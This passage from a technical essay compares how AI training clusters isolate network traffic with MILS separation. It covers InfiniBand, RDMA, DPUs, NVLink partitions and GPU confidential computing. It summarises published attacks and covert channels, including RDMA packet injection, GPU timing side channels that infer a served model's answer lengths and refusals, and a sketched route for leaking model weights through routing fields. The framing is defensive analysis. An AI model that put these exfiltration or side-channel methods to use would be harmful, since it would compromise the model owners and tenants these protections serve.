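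TELETEL built a prototype switch that makes timing more predictable on SpaceWire, another network for spacecraft. The switch checks packet sizes, limits how fast each sender can transmit, and sends the most urgent packets first. TELETEL tested it with eight nodes, first with one switch and then with two in series, and the delays stayed within the specification.

This approach probably takes less planning than a timetable that fixes every frame's departure time. But it lacks the property the encryption device needs, because packets with the same priority can still delay one another.

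## What isolates traffic in AI cluster fabrics today

Companies that run AI clusters already divide their networks into partitions, mostly because cloud providers rent parts of one cluster to customers (*tenants*) who do not trust one another. A partition in a cluster is usually a group of nodes or GPUs that may communicate with each other but not with anything else, whereas a partition in MILS is a share of one computer.

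Four questions help compare the two kinds. Does the partition stop every flow the policy does not list? Does it limit how much one tenant can delay another's traffic? Who can change it while the cluster is running? What public evidence is there that it works? The answers depend heavily on the network adapter, because training clusters rely on RDMA to move data between nodes.

### How one computer writes to another's memory

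Normally, the operating system's kernel handles every packet that arrives and passes it to the right program. RDMA leaves the kernel out once a connection exists. Suppose that crypto, on node 1, sends its encrypted packets to black, on node 2, by writing them straight into black's memory. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, describe the general procedure, which in this case goes roughly as follows:

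1. Black sets aside a buffer and *registers* it with node 2's adapter, with help from the operating system. The adapter stores the buffer's physical location and access rights, and issues a *remote key* for it.
2. Crypto and black each create a *queue pair*, with one queue for sending and one for receiving, and connect the two pairs.
3. Black tells crypto the buffer's address and remote key.
4. Crypto puts a write request in its send queue, with the address and the key. The request goes directly to node 1's adapter.
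5. That adapter fetches the data from crypto's memory by DMA and sends it.
6. Node 2's adapter checks the key and the access rights, then writes the data into black's buffer, also by DMA. Node 2's processor takes no part.

Programs can read remote memory in the same way. If crypto registered a buffer that others could read but not write, and black fetched packets from it, the buffer would closely resemble a MILS port. But the two programs could set up such a port at any time, whereas a static separation kernel creates all its ports from configuration data at start-up.

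In the internet standard *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007), a privileged resource manager, typically part of the operating system, fills in the adapter's tables, and the adapter enforces them on each packet. The adapter also groups buffers and queue pairs into *protection domains*, and a buffer's key works only on queue pairs in the buffer's domain. The standard recommends that connections share a domain only if their owners trust each other not to attack.

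A separation kernel also fills in tables and leaves hardware to enforce them, but that hardware, the memory-management unit, is a fairly simple circuit that responds to programs on the same computer. An RDMA adapter is closer to a computer in its own right, with firmware, caches and a packet-processing pipeline, and it responds to requests from other machines. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses the access controls inside it. Even a perfect proof of the kernel would therefore not cover the adapter's checks.

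### Weaknesses in the keys

Early research found that the keys gave poor protection. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) reported that the first 500 buffers received keys in rising order, which made the keys easy to guess. Someone who also guessed a buffer's address could read or overwrite its contents.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protections in InfiniBand and related networks were insufficient against attackers on the network and on the connected computers. It demonstrated packet forgery, unauthorised memory access and denial of service. In a workshop talk, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations.

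*NeVerMore* (2022) describes the attack closest to a failure of a MILS partition. It showed that an unprivileged user could inject packets into other users' RDMA connections on the same adapter and gain unauthorised access to networked storage. The operating system's protections did not stop this because the packets bypassed the kernel. The paper proposes fixes for makers of adapters and storage software.

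Another weakness is that the key in a packet is only an access token, and anyone who can read the packet can read the key. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues therefore proposed sRDMA, in which the adapters authenticate and encrypt messages.

NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the current guide from the main supplier, emphasises that the adapter's silicon checks the remote key and that even an attacker with full control of the host cannot disable the check. This is an advantage over a check in the host's software, but it does not stop someone who has the right key. The attacks are several years old, and newer adapters may assign keys less predictably. Still, the guide confirms that InfiniBand's keys remain access tokens and are not used for encryption.

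### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand is a type of network common in supercomputers and AI clusters. A central program, the *subnet manager*, discovers the devices, gives them addresses and loads routing tables into the switches. It also assigns each port to one or more partitions.

Each ordinary packet carries a 16-bit *partition key*, or P_Key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Two members of a partition can communicate unless both are limited. Adapters discard packets whose key does not match their tables. The operator can also enable this check on the neighbouring switch, which is useful when a node's own adapter might be compromised.

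Suppose each of the four components in the encryption device has its own node. The operator could create one partition for each arrow: red and crypto, red and the bypass, crypto and black, and the bypass and black. Red and black would then share no partition, so ordinary packets could not pass directly between them.

Partition keys do not fully match MILS because they cannot restrict traffic to one direction. If the bypass can send to black, black can also send to the bypass. The default partition also connects every node to the subnet manager. If ordinary nodes were full members of it, red could reach black through it regardless of the other four partitions. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore tell operators to make ordinary nodes limited members.

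Partition keys do not control timing. Packets from different partitions can still queue for the same link, so red could delay crypto's packets as it did on ordinary Ethernet. InfiniBand's quality-of-service settings can divide a link's capacity, but this only reduces interference.

### Who controls the subnet manager

The subnet manager can redraw every partition while the cluster is running, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. Its own packets are exempt from partition keys. A separate *management key*, or M_Key, protects each port's settings from changes by anyone else. According to the manual for NVIDIA's fabric-management software, the manager can calculate a different key for each port from one master key and the port's identity number. Anyone who stole the master key could do the same. Operators can instead have the manager choose random keys and replace them regularly. NVIDIA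 recommends replacing them every 24 hours.

When a port receives a wrong management key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for an answer. If none arrives within a set time, 60 seconds in the recommended settings, the port drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. Operators can make the waiting time infinite, but then a replacement can't take over this way if the manager fails. InfiniBand's designers wanted the network to recover from faults, but a MILS designer would probably reject this weakness because MILS requires a forbidden channel to stay closed even if something has failed.

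Device identity is another weak point, because the subnet manager recognises a device by a number stored in its flash memory, and a compromised adapter could report a false one. NVIDIA addresses this with a file that lists every switch port and the device that should be connected to it. The manager compares the network with this file and can isolate any device that should not be there. This resembles D-MILS's plan to check configuration files against the original model. The operator has to update the file whenever the network changes, which could be a lot of work in a large cluster.

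Many of these protections are optional. In a blog post about one-click security settings, NVIDIA concedes that customers underuse them and introduces three profiles. "General", the basic profile, is for single-tenant clusters. "Bare Metal Cloud" turns on isolation by partition key. "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds the full set of management keys and limits how fast each node can send management packets. An AI company that owns its whole cluster might well pick "General", although it would give little protection against an intruder on one of the company's own nodes.

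The same post describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated", which contradicts the company's own guide. The separation is only logical. The post also describes a "Security Health Score" based on settings and logs. The score can reveal a missing key or a badly configured partition, but it does not test whether the adapters and switches behave as configured.

### Virtual networks on Ethernet

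Many clusters instead use Ethernet with a version of RDMA called RoCE, where operators separate tenants with virtual networks. A switch or adapter labels each packet with its tenant's network, or filters packets by address, and delivers them only within that network.

If software on the host adds the label, anyone with administrator rights on the host can change the policy. A tenant who rents a whole machine has those rights, so the operator needs to enforce the policy in the switch or the adapter.

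Several tenants can also share one adapter through SR-IOV, which makes it appear as several virtual adapters, each with its own queue pairs and memory tables. But the virtual adapters still share the physical adapter's caches and processing pipelines.

Kim and colleagues tested how well this isolates performance on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 adapter. They ran a victim and an attacker in separate containers (isolated software environments that share one operating system), each with its own virtual adapter. The attacker followed the RDMA protocol but overused the adapter. The victim's data rate fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second, and delays grew by a factor of up to 1,117. When three victims ran at once, each lost more than 90% of its capacity.

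The scarce resource was inside the adapter, and the attacker's traffic stayed below 5 gigabits per second, so a bandwidth limit like the one in a TTEthernet switch might not have helped.

The proposed fix, HT-Verbs, would monitor how much each container uses the adapter and slow down the heaviest users. Kim and colleagues have not yet built it. It might prevent such extreme slowdowns, but a tenant who stayed under the threshold could still cause small delays, which are enough for a covert signal.

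### Moving the policy out of the host

A *data processing unit*, or DPU, is a network adapter with a general-purpose processor of its own. It can hold the tenant policy where software on the host cannot reach it, much as Rushby and Randell's trusted boxes did in 1983. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField device:

- In *NIC mode*, the host controls the device as an ordinary adapter. On BlueField-3, the device's own processor cores are inactive.
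- In *DPU mode*, those cores run a virtual switch that controls all the host's network traffic. At start-up, the host has no network access until the switch has loaded its rules.
- *Zero Trust mode* works like DPU mode but can also stop the host from replacing the device's firmware, reading its hardware counters or taking control of its ports.

DPU mode alone gives limited protection against an intruder who controls the host. By default, the host's administrator can switch the device back to NIC mode, which removes the virtual switch after the next reset. The operator can lock this command. In Zero Trust mode, the host cannot change the mode, and the data centre's administrator manages the device from the device's own processor or over a separate connection. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* gives instructions for such a set-up, in which the host is untrusted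 and all management traffic uses a separate network.

This arrangement is probably the closest thing in today's clusters to the MILS Network System. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel still has to get past the DPU. The DPU could stop red's node from sending anything to black's node, regardless of what software either node ran.

But the DPU contains far more software than the 1983 box, including firmware, an operating system, a virtual switch and management software. For speed, the virtual switch may examine only the first packet of each flow and then install a hardware rule to handle the rest, so the policy depends on both the switch and the hardware working correctly. A DPU also does not guarantee predictable timing, and the adapter that Kim and colleagues overloaded was a BlueField-3.

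NVIDIA's SuperNICs, the BlueField models it sells for traffic between GPUs, ship in NIC mode. The company says this mode uses less power and improves network performance. An operator who wants the stronger separation therefore has to change the default and accept higher power use and some loss of performance on the busiest part of the network.

A DPU also cannot filter traffic that never passes through it, such as data that GPUs exchange over NVLink.

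### NVLink partitions

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In NVIDIA's current large systems, special switches join up to 72 GPUs in a rack, and the operator can divide these GPUs into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and different partitions never share a link. The user manual for NVIDIA's switches states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them.

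This is stronger than what partition keys offer, because tenants share no links on which they could delay each other's packets, but it is less flexible. In the encryption device, crypto must communicate with both red and black, which must stay apart from each other. If each ran on its own GPU, crypto's GPU would have to belong to two partitions, which NVLink does not allow. The operator could put all three in one partition, which would let red reach black, or keep them apart and use another network for some of the permitted communication. NVLink partitions suit tenants who don't need to communicate with each other, but not components that must communicate only in certain ways.

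Control software on the switches sets the partitions. Changing them disrupts running work, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause users' jobs first. In NVIDIA's example, after the switch changes its settings, the GPUs report the wrong partition number until someone resets them. Changing a timetable in D-MILS raised a similar problem. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes software that also lets tenants assign their GPUs to logical partitions, so in some systems tenants can start a change too.

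*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports tests of a newer eight-GPU system, the B300. The management software offered 15 possible partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each could see only its own pair. Within one partition, GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second.

The tests support NVIDIA's description, although they were not attempts to break the separation. They also showed that a GPU can give a tenant signed evidence of its own state, but the tenant has no such evidence about the *fabric manager*, the program that sets up the partitions, or about the switches' routing tables. If the fabric manager connected a GPU to the wrong partition, the tenant would depend on the operator to notice. The paper suggests signing the routing tables and moving the fabric manager into a protected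 virtual machine that can prove what software it is running.

NVIDIA itself calls NVLink partitioning "one piece of the puzzle", since it does not separate tenants on other networks or in storage.

### Leaks between separate accelerators

Giving each tenant separate GPUs does not always stop leaks, because the GPUs may still share other hardware. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied two older generations of NVLink, which connect GPUs without switches. It showed that two cooperating programs on different GPUs could communicate secretly by detecting delays on a shared link. They sent about 70,600 bits per second, with about 5% of the bits wrong.

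The team also put a victim and a spy in separate virtual machines, each with its own two GPUs. Neither machine was using the only NVLink connection between them. The spy could still identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, scoring nearly 89% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. The leak came from performance counters, which reflected traffic elsewhere in the system. The researchers set up both virtual machines themselves inside one rented Google machine, so they did not show one Google customer spying on another.

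Blocking access to the counters would remove that leak, but it would not help where a spy and a victim share a link, because timing alone still gave a score above 83%. Zhang and colleagues left systems with NVLink switches for later work. The rule that different partitions share no links should prevent delays of this kind, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

Several tenants can also share a single GPU, which NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides into smaller, isolated GPUs. *PAGE404* (2026) found that on the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, these divisions share hardware that counts memory accesses and helps decide where to store data. Tenants could use this hardware to signal across the divisions, and a spy could learn about a tenant who was using only the CPU.

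One tenant can spy on another even when their GPUs have no NVLink connection. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two tenants with separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs used the server's main memory through the same memory controller, so one tenant could detect the other's activity from small delays to its own reads. Cooperating tenants could send 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors. When the victim was a language model that kept sending data to main memory, the spy's estimates of its answer lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. For models that kept refusals short, the spy could often tell when the model had refused a request.

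The channel apparently came from the unit that checks devices' memory accesses, which MILS designers need in order to confine DMA. This unit looks up permissions in tables in main memory, so its lookups compete with other traffic. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the unit off and returned when they turned it back on.

Song and colleagues found two defences. The operator can put tenants on different memory controllers, which cut the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one, or make the victim's transfers all touch about the same amount of memory. The attack failed on about a third of fresh runs, and a widely used commercial-style serving system did not leak measurably because its transfers came in bursts. The victims were models answering requests, so the results do not show how much a training run would leak.

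These channels are too slow to be a good way to steal a large model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 8 trillion bits, which would take about 3.6 years to copy at the NVLink rate and nearly 13,000 years through the memory controller. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds through the slower channel. An owner who stores the weights encrypted should therefore worry more about leaks of the key than of the weights.

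### How the mechanisms compare

The first three of the four questions have different answers for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Stops unlisted flows | Bounds timing interference | Who can change it at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partitions | Between ports, but permitted flows are two-way | No | The subnet manager |
| Virtual networks on Ethernet | Between tenants | No | Whoever controls the labels and filters |
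| NVLink partitions | Between groups of GPUs | On the links, by design | The switches' control software |
| DPU in Zero Trust mode | Between the host and the rest of the network | Not by itself | The data centre's administrator |

The public assurance evidence for all four consists mainly of the vendor's documentation and a small number of academic tests. No formal proof or high-level security certificate appears to be public for the adapters' firmware, the subnet manager or the NVLink control software. An outsider therefore cannot build the platform half of a MILS assurance case from the public evidence. The components may still be well made, and NVIDIA may have tested them extensively in private.

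Large cloud companies can produce stronger evidence when they design for it. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors. Amazon reports proofs that the engine matches its specification and preserves the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement on the research mailing list TYPES/announce, describes the confidentiality result as a form of noninterference that allows for permitted flows, which is close to the partition guarantee. The proofs cover separation within one server, and nothing comparable seems to exist for a GPU fabric.

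The mechanisms in the table are mostly meant to keep one customer's job away from another's, but a frontier training run is a single job. Its nodes have to exchange slices of the weights, so the operator would normally put them all in the same partition. If an intruder took over one node, the partition would still block traffic to the storage system or other tenants if they were outside it, but not to the thousands of other nodes in the run, because the policy allows those flows.

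## Encryption in place of a trusted network

Partitions in today's clusters hold only if the switches, adapters and management software work as intended. They depend much less on the network if the endpoints encrypt and authenticate everything they send. If a switch misroutes a packet, the machine that receives it cannot read it, and receivers reject any packet altered in transit.

In 1983, Rushby and Randell used encryption to protect their shared cable, with trusted boxes to hold the keys. A training cluster has no such boxes. Its data starts in one GPU and may pass through a processor, an adapter and several switches before it reaches another GPU. The model's owner has to decide which of these devices should hold keys, and needs some evidence that those devices can be trusted with them.

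### How a GPU gets its keys

Chip makers offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware sets up a protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Such an area is a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA extends one from the processor to the GPU. Together with NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, their account gives roughly this sequence:

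1. The processor starts a virtual machine in memory that it encrypts. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD's version is SEV-SNP. The host's own operating system never has the key.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
3. The GPU's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read.
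4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report of what they are and what software they have loaded. This step is *attestation*. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. A verification service compares the reports with known good values. If they match, the owner can release secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

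After that, the processor and GPU encrypt what they send each other over PCIe, the connection between them. The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the processor encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected area called a *bounce buffer*. The GPU fetches it by DMA and decrypts it internally. Both sides count messages, so the receiver rejects an old message that someone sends again.

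A newer standard, TDISP, removes this detour by letting the GPU access protected memory directly over an encrypted link. Blackwell, NVIDIA's previous GPU generation, can use TDISP with a compatible processor and software. But Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the necessary support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

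D-MILS left out attestation, which gives a distant party evidence that a machine started with the right software. Attestation does not show that the software is correct. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of NVIDIA's system, reports that it has proprietary components and undocumented functions. An owner can therefore check that a GPU is running NVIDIA's firmware, but has to trust NVIDIA for the quality of that firmware. NVIDIA also says the system is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

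### From one server to the whole job

On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, a protected virtual machine can use one GPU or all eight in a server, but the data the eight exchange over NVLink is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic as well, for up to eight GPUs. The current Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

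The owner needs network encryption between racks. MACsec, the Ethernet standard that Loveless and colleagues suggested for spacecraft, protects one link at a time. Each switch decrypts a packet and encrypts it again for the next link, so a compromised switch can read all the packets that pass through it, although a wiretapper on a link cannot. IPsec works from end to end, but an endpoint normally stores separate keys for each of its peers. If 100,000 endpoints all communicated with one another, each would need keys for 99,999 others. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that endpoints calculate keys when they need them.

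Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI networks, does something similar. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who wrote the specification, explain its optional security layer in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). A *secure domain* is a group of adapters that share one key. A management service decides who belongs to the domain, distributes the key and replaces it from time to time. In the mode meant for distributed jobs, each adapter derives its own sending key from the domain key and details such as its address. A receiver can repeat the calculation, so it doesn't have to store a key for every sender.

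Separate sending keys also last longer. The encryption method becomes unsafe after too many packets under one key, and Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$ packets, depending on the assumptions. At 400 gigabits per second, an adapter sends about 12 million 4,096-byte packets per second, so it would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes. If a thousand adapters all used the domain key directly, they would reach the upper limit in 2 seconds.

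However, any adapter with the domain key can calculate every other member's sending key. One compromised member could read any of the domain's packets that it intercepted, and forge packets from any other member. Smaller domains would limit the damage. The encryption device would need a separate domain for each of its four arrows, much like the InfiniBand partitions.

Only the adapters have to support this layer, because switches can forward the packets without decrypting them. Rambus sells chip designs for it that run at up to 1.6 terabits per second. Lockwood reports in *Ultra Ethernet* that AMD describes its Pollara 400 adapter as "Ultra Ethernet ready", which leaves open whether it includes the optional security layer. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) show that the consortium was still clarifying key derivation details in July 2026.

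By late 2026, the available protection reached this far:

| Protection | Products | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory and attestation for the processor | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | One virtual machine on one server |
| Attested GPU and encrypted PCIe | NVIDIA Hopper | One GPU, or eight with unencrypted NVLink |
| The same, plus encrypted NVLink | NVIDIA Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Up to eight GPUs in one server |
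| The same across a rack | NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |
| Network encryption | NVIDIA's DOCA software; adapters with Ultra Ethernet's security layer | Potentially the whole job, but only from adapter to adapter |

No product appears to join several racks into one attested domain. An owner could try to build such a domain by giving the network keys only to racks that pass attestation. The data would also need protection between each GPU and its network adapter, which is why Ultra Ethernet's designers expect owners to combine its security layer with TDISP.

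### Measured costs

How much encryption slows training depends mainly on how often GPUs exchange data. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines training in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and all-reduces add up the *gradients*, the numbers that determine how each weight should change.

The GPUs usually do this in a ring. Each of $n$ GPUs divides its gradients into $n$ pieces. In each of the first $n-1$ steps, every GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each GPU then has the total for one piece, and a further $n-1$ steps pass the totals around. In a TEE, every GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at each step. With $k$ all-reduces per batch, each GPU performs

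$$2 \times 2(n-1) \times k = 4k(n-1)$$

cryptographic operations. For GPT-2 XL, a small language model by today's standards, $k$ was 142. Four GPUs therefore needed 1,704 operations each per batch.

NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training, so the team emulated the encryption with its own code on H100 GPUs. With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average as without encryption, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. With eight GPUs, it took about 16 times as long on average. Sending gradients in pieces of about 430 megabytes instead of 44 reduced the number of transfers per batch from 145 to 9. The encryption overhead per transfer rose by 60%, but the total overhead fell by about 90%. Training GPT-2 XL on four GPUs still took three times as long as without encryption.

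Real hardware does much better. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200 GPUs in one server, comparing the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, ran similar tests on eight B300s (also Blackwell) and eight H200s (Hopper). The table converts all their results to lost throughput:

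| GPUs | Training task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| 8 × B200 | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| 8 × B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 21% |
| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning a small add-on | 30% |
| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 18% |
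| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning a small add-on | 32% |

Lighter tasks lose more performance because the fixed overhead is a larger share of their running time. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the loss to encrypted communication between GPUs. But Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. Much of the delay therefore probably comes from how the firmware sets up each operation, which NVIDIA could improve. Large transfers on Blackwell kept 89% of their speed.

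Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Verma and Drean's training figures come from a single run in each mode. Still, the results suggest that a training run inside one server loses between a tenth and a third of its speed. The slowdown can be smaller when running a finished model. NVIDIA reports losses of 1% to 7.5% with tuned software, while Yin and Wang (2026) measured 13% to 27%.

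None of these tests covers training across several servers, where the slowdown could be much greater. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct RDMA between the GPU and the network adapter. Data must go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. On their system, the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit adapter can handle.

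Suppose eight-GPU servers train a 70-billion-parameter model, and each GPU combines an eighth of the gradients with its counterparts in the other servers. At two bytes per number, each GPU's share is 17.5 gigabytes. In a large ring, each GPU sends almost twice that, or about 35 gigabytes, per batch. This takes 0.7 seconds at the adapter's full speed and 3.5 seconds over the encrypted path. Software can run part of the transfer during computation, but the owner of a large cluster would probably wait for TDISP.

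### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches can add gradients. Each GPU sends its $D$ bytes of gradients to the switch, which returns the total. In a ring of $n$ GPUs, each would send $2D(n-1)/n$ bytes. For eight GPUs, using the switch reduces what each one sends by 43% and replaces the ring's 14 steps with a single trip to the switch and back.

But a switch has to read the gradients to add them. With ordinary encryption, adding two encrypted values produces nonsense, and the result would fail authentication anyway. The owner could give the switches the keys, but that would put the switches back in the trusted computing base and expose the whole job's gradients to them. The totals alone are valuable, because someone who recorded every total and knew the starting weights and training settings could in principle recompute the finished model.

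It is possible to add numbers without reading them. Arrange the GPUs in a circle, and let GPU $i$ and the next one share a fresh random number $r_i$ for each value. If $x_i$ is GPU $i$'s gradient, written as a 32-bit integer, it sends

$$y_i = x_i + r_i - r_{i-1} \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

Each random number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the switch gets the correct total without any single GPU's contribution being revealed to it. To hide the total as well, one GPU can add another random number that all the GPUs share and later subtract.

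This method is exact only for integers. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, and rounding would keep the random numbers from cancelling out completely. The method also doesn't authenticate anything, so a compromised switch could return a false total and damage the training run without being detected.

In current products, encryption takes priority. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks NVLink multicast, a related feature in which a switch copies data to several GPUs, and that software has to work without it.

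### What the network can still see and do

Encrypted packets wait in the same queues as any others, so red can still signal to black by delaying crypto's packets.

Ultra Ethernet switches mark packets to warn of congestion, and senders slow down in response. The switches do not have the keys, so endpoints cannot authenticate these marks. A compromised switch could also mark packets falsely to slow a training run, or drop them. NVIDIA's confidential computing does not protect against denial of service either, since whoever operates the machine can cut its power. Encryption also adds ways for a system to fail. Faulty keys stopped the first trial of the Distributed Secure System at one site, and in a training cluster an outage of the key service could stop the whole job.

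The pattern of traffic also reveals what kind of model the owner is training. Suppose someone taps one GPU's link in a ring of four and sees it send 9 gigabytes per batch. A GPU in a ring of $n$ sends $2D(n-1)/n$ bytes to combine $D$ bytes of gradients, so the gradients take up 6 gigabytes. At four bytes each, the model has 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL. The number of bursts also hints at the kind of model. Lee and colleagues counted only five all-reduces per batch for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. Pauses could show when a node has failed. Padding and dummy traffic would hide these patterns, as they hide silent slots on a time-triggered network, but would use up capacity.

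None of this reveals the weights. But a compromised endpoint could leak them, because switches need some information unencrypted. In Ultra Ethernet, every packet carries a 16-bit number that the sending adapter sets and the switches use to pick a route. A compromised adapter could hide data in that number for an accomplice who controls a switch or taps a cable. At 12 million packets per second, it could leak up to 195 megabits per second, enough to send a trillion one-byte weights in about 11 hours. The leak would be hard to notice, because uncompromised adapters may set the number at random, and the hidden data would also look random if encrypted.

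This is the same problem as Rushby's bypass. A trusted component could replace the censor and choose the routing numbers itself, so that an untrusted adapter cannot influence them.

### The part of the guarantee that encryption replaces

In the two-node encryption device, seven components had to work correctly to keep red's unencrypted data from black. With endpoint encryption, the switches no longer have to work correctly to protect the contents of messages, because they handle only encrypted data and cannot change it without detection. The same is true of the adapters if the data is encrypted before it reaches them. With Ultra Ethernet's security layer, the adapters do the encrypting, so they must still work correctly.

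The kernels and drivers also stay on the list, because something has to force red's data through the encryption and keep black away from the wrong keys. Red and black may both be malicious. If they could choose their own keys, red could encrypt its data with a key that black knew, and the network would deliver the message normally. A component outside red's control has to assign the keys, and another has to discard any packet for black that arrives under a different key. Confidential computing does not do this by itself, because it protects a program from the machine's operator but doesn't restrict where the program may send data.

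The service that hands out keys belongs to the trusted computing base because, like the subnet manager in an InfiniBand network, it can change which endpoints may communicate while the job is running.

Encryption also changes what the guarantee means. Noninterference requires black's observations to be identical whenever the policy does not allow black to know the difference. An encrypted message looks different when its contents change, so if black can intercept it, black's observations change too. The guarantee is then only that no feasible amount of computing could extract anything useful from them. This is good enough for most purposes, but the argument for the network now depends on cryptography and on keeping the keys secret.

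A node that holds the keys legitimately can read everything meant for it. Attestation makes it harder to start such a node with malicious software. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software after start-up gets the same access, and the start-up report still looks correct. In a training run, that access can include the weights.

Encryption does nothing to keep the promise of predictable timing.

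## Whether training traffic could follow a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule could provide that guarantee if someone knows in advance which messages will be sent and when. A table with three rows was enough for the encryption device. A training cluster moves vastly more data, but a training run repeats nearly the same steps thousands of times, so a fixed schedule is more plausible than the cluster's size suggests.

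### What a ring sends

Ring all-reduce is about as regular as network traffic gets. In each of its $2(n-1)$ steps, every one of the $n$ GPUs passes one piece of the gradients to its neighbour. If the gradients take up $D$ bytes, each piece is $D/n$ bytes, so over the whole operation each GPU sends

$$2(n-1) \times \frac{D}{n} = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,D.$$

This stays just under $2D$ however many GPUs join the ring. To get the time, *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) adds a fixed delay $\alpha$ for each step and divides the data by the link's bandwidth $\beta$:

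$$T = 2(n-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{D}{\beta}.$$

Suppose that 64 GPUs train a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, so that $D$ is 16 gigabytes. Each GPU sends 31.5 gigabytes, in 126 steps of 250 megabytes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the training networks of OpenAI and Microsoft, where each adapter runs at up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. At that speed, each step takes 2.5 milliseconds and the whole all-reduce takes 0.315 seconds. The fixed delays hardly matter. The paper reports a delay of 6.54 microseconds between distant GPUs, which adds less than a millisecond over 126 steps.

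TTEthernet is far slower: its time-triggered traffic has to run at 100 megabits or 1 gigabit per second, according to *Automatic implementation of TTEthernet-based time-triggered avionics applications* (Gorcitz, Carle and colleagues, 2015). At a gigabit, the same all-reduce would take 252 seconds. A virtual link also carries only one frame of less than 1,499 bytes per period, and each 250-megabyte piece would fill about 167,000 frames. Nobody could train a large model over TTEthernet as it exists, so the question is whether its scheduling method would work on links 800 times as fast.

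For small messages, delays take up most of the time, so a ring is a poor choice. *PCCL* (2025) compares it with recursive halving and doubling, which sends the same amount of data in $2\log_2 n$ rounds. For 64 GPUs, that is 12 rounds instead of the ring's 126. The GPUs change partners in every round, so the timetable is more complicated, but the sequence of partners is the same every time.

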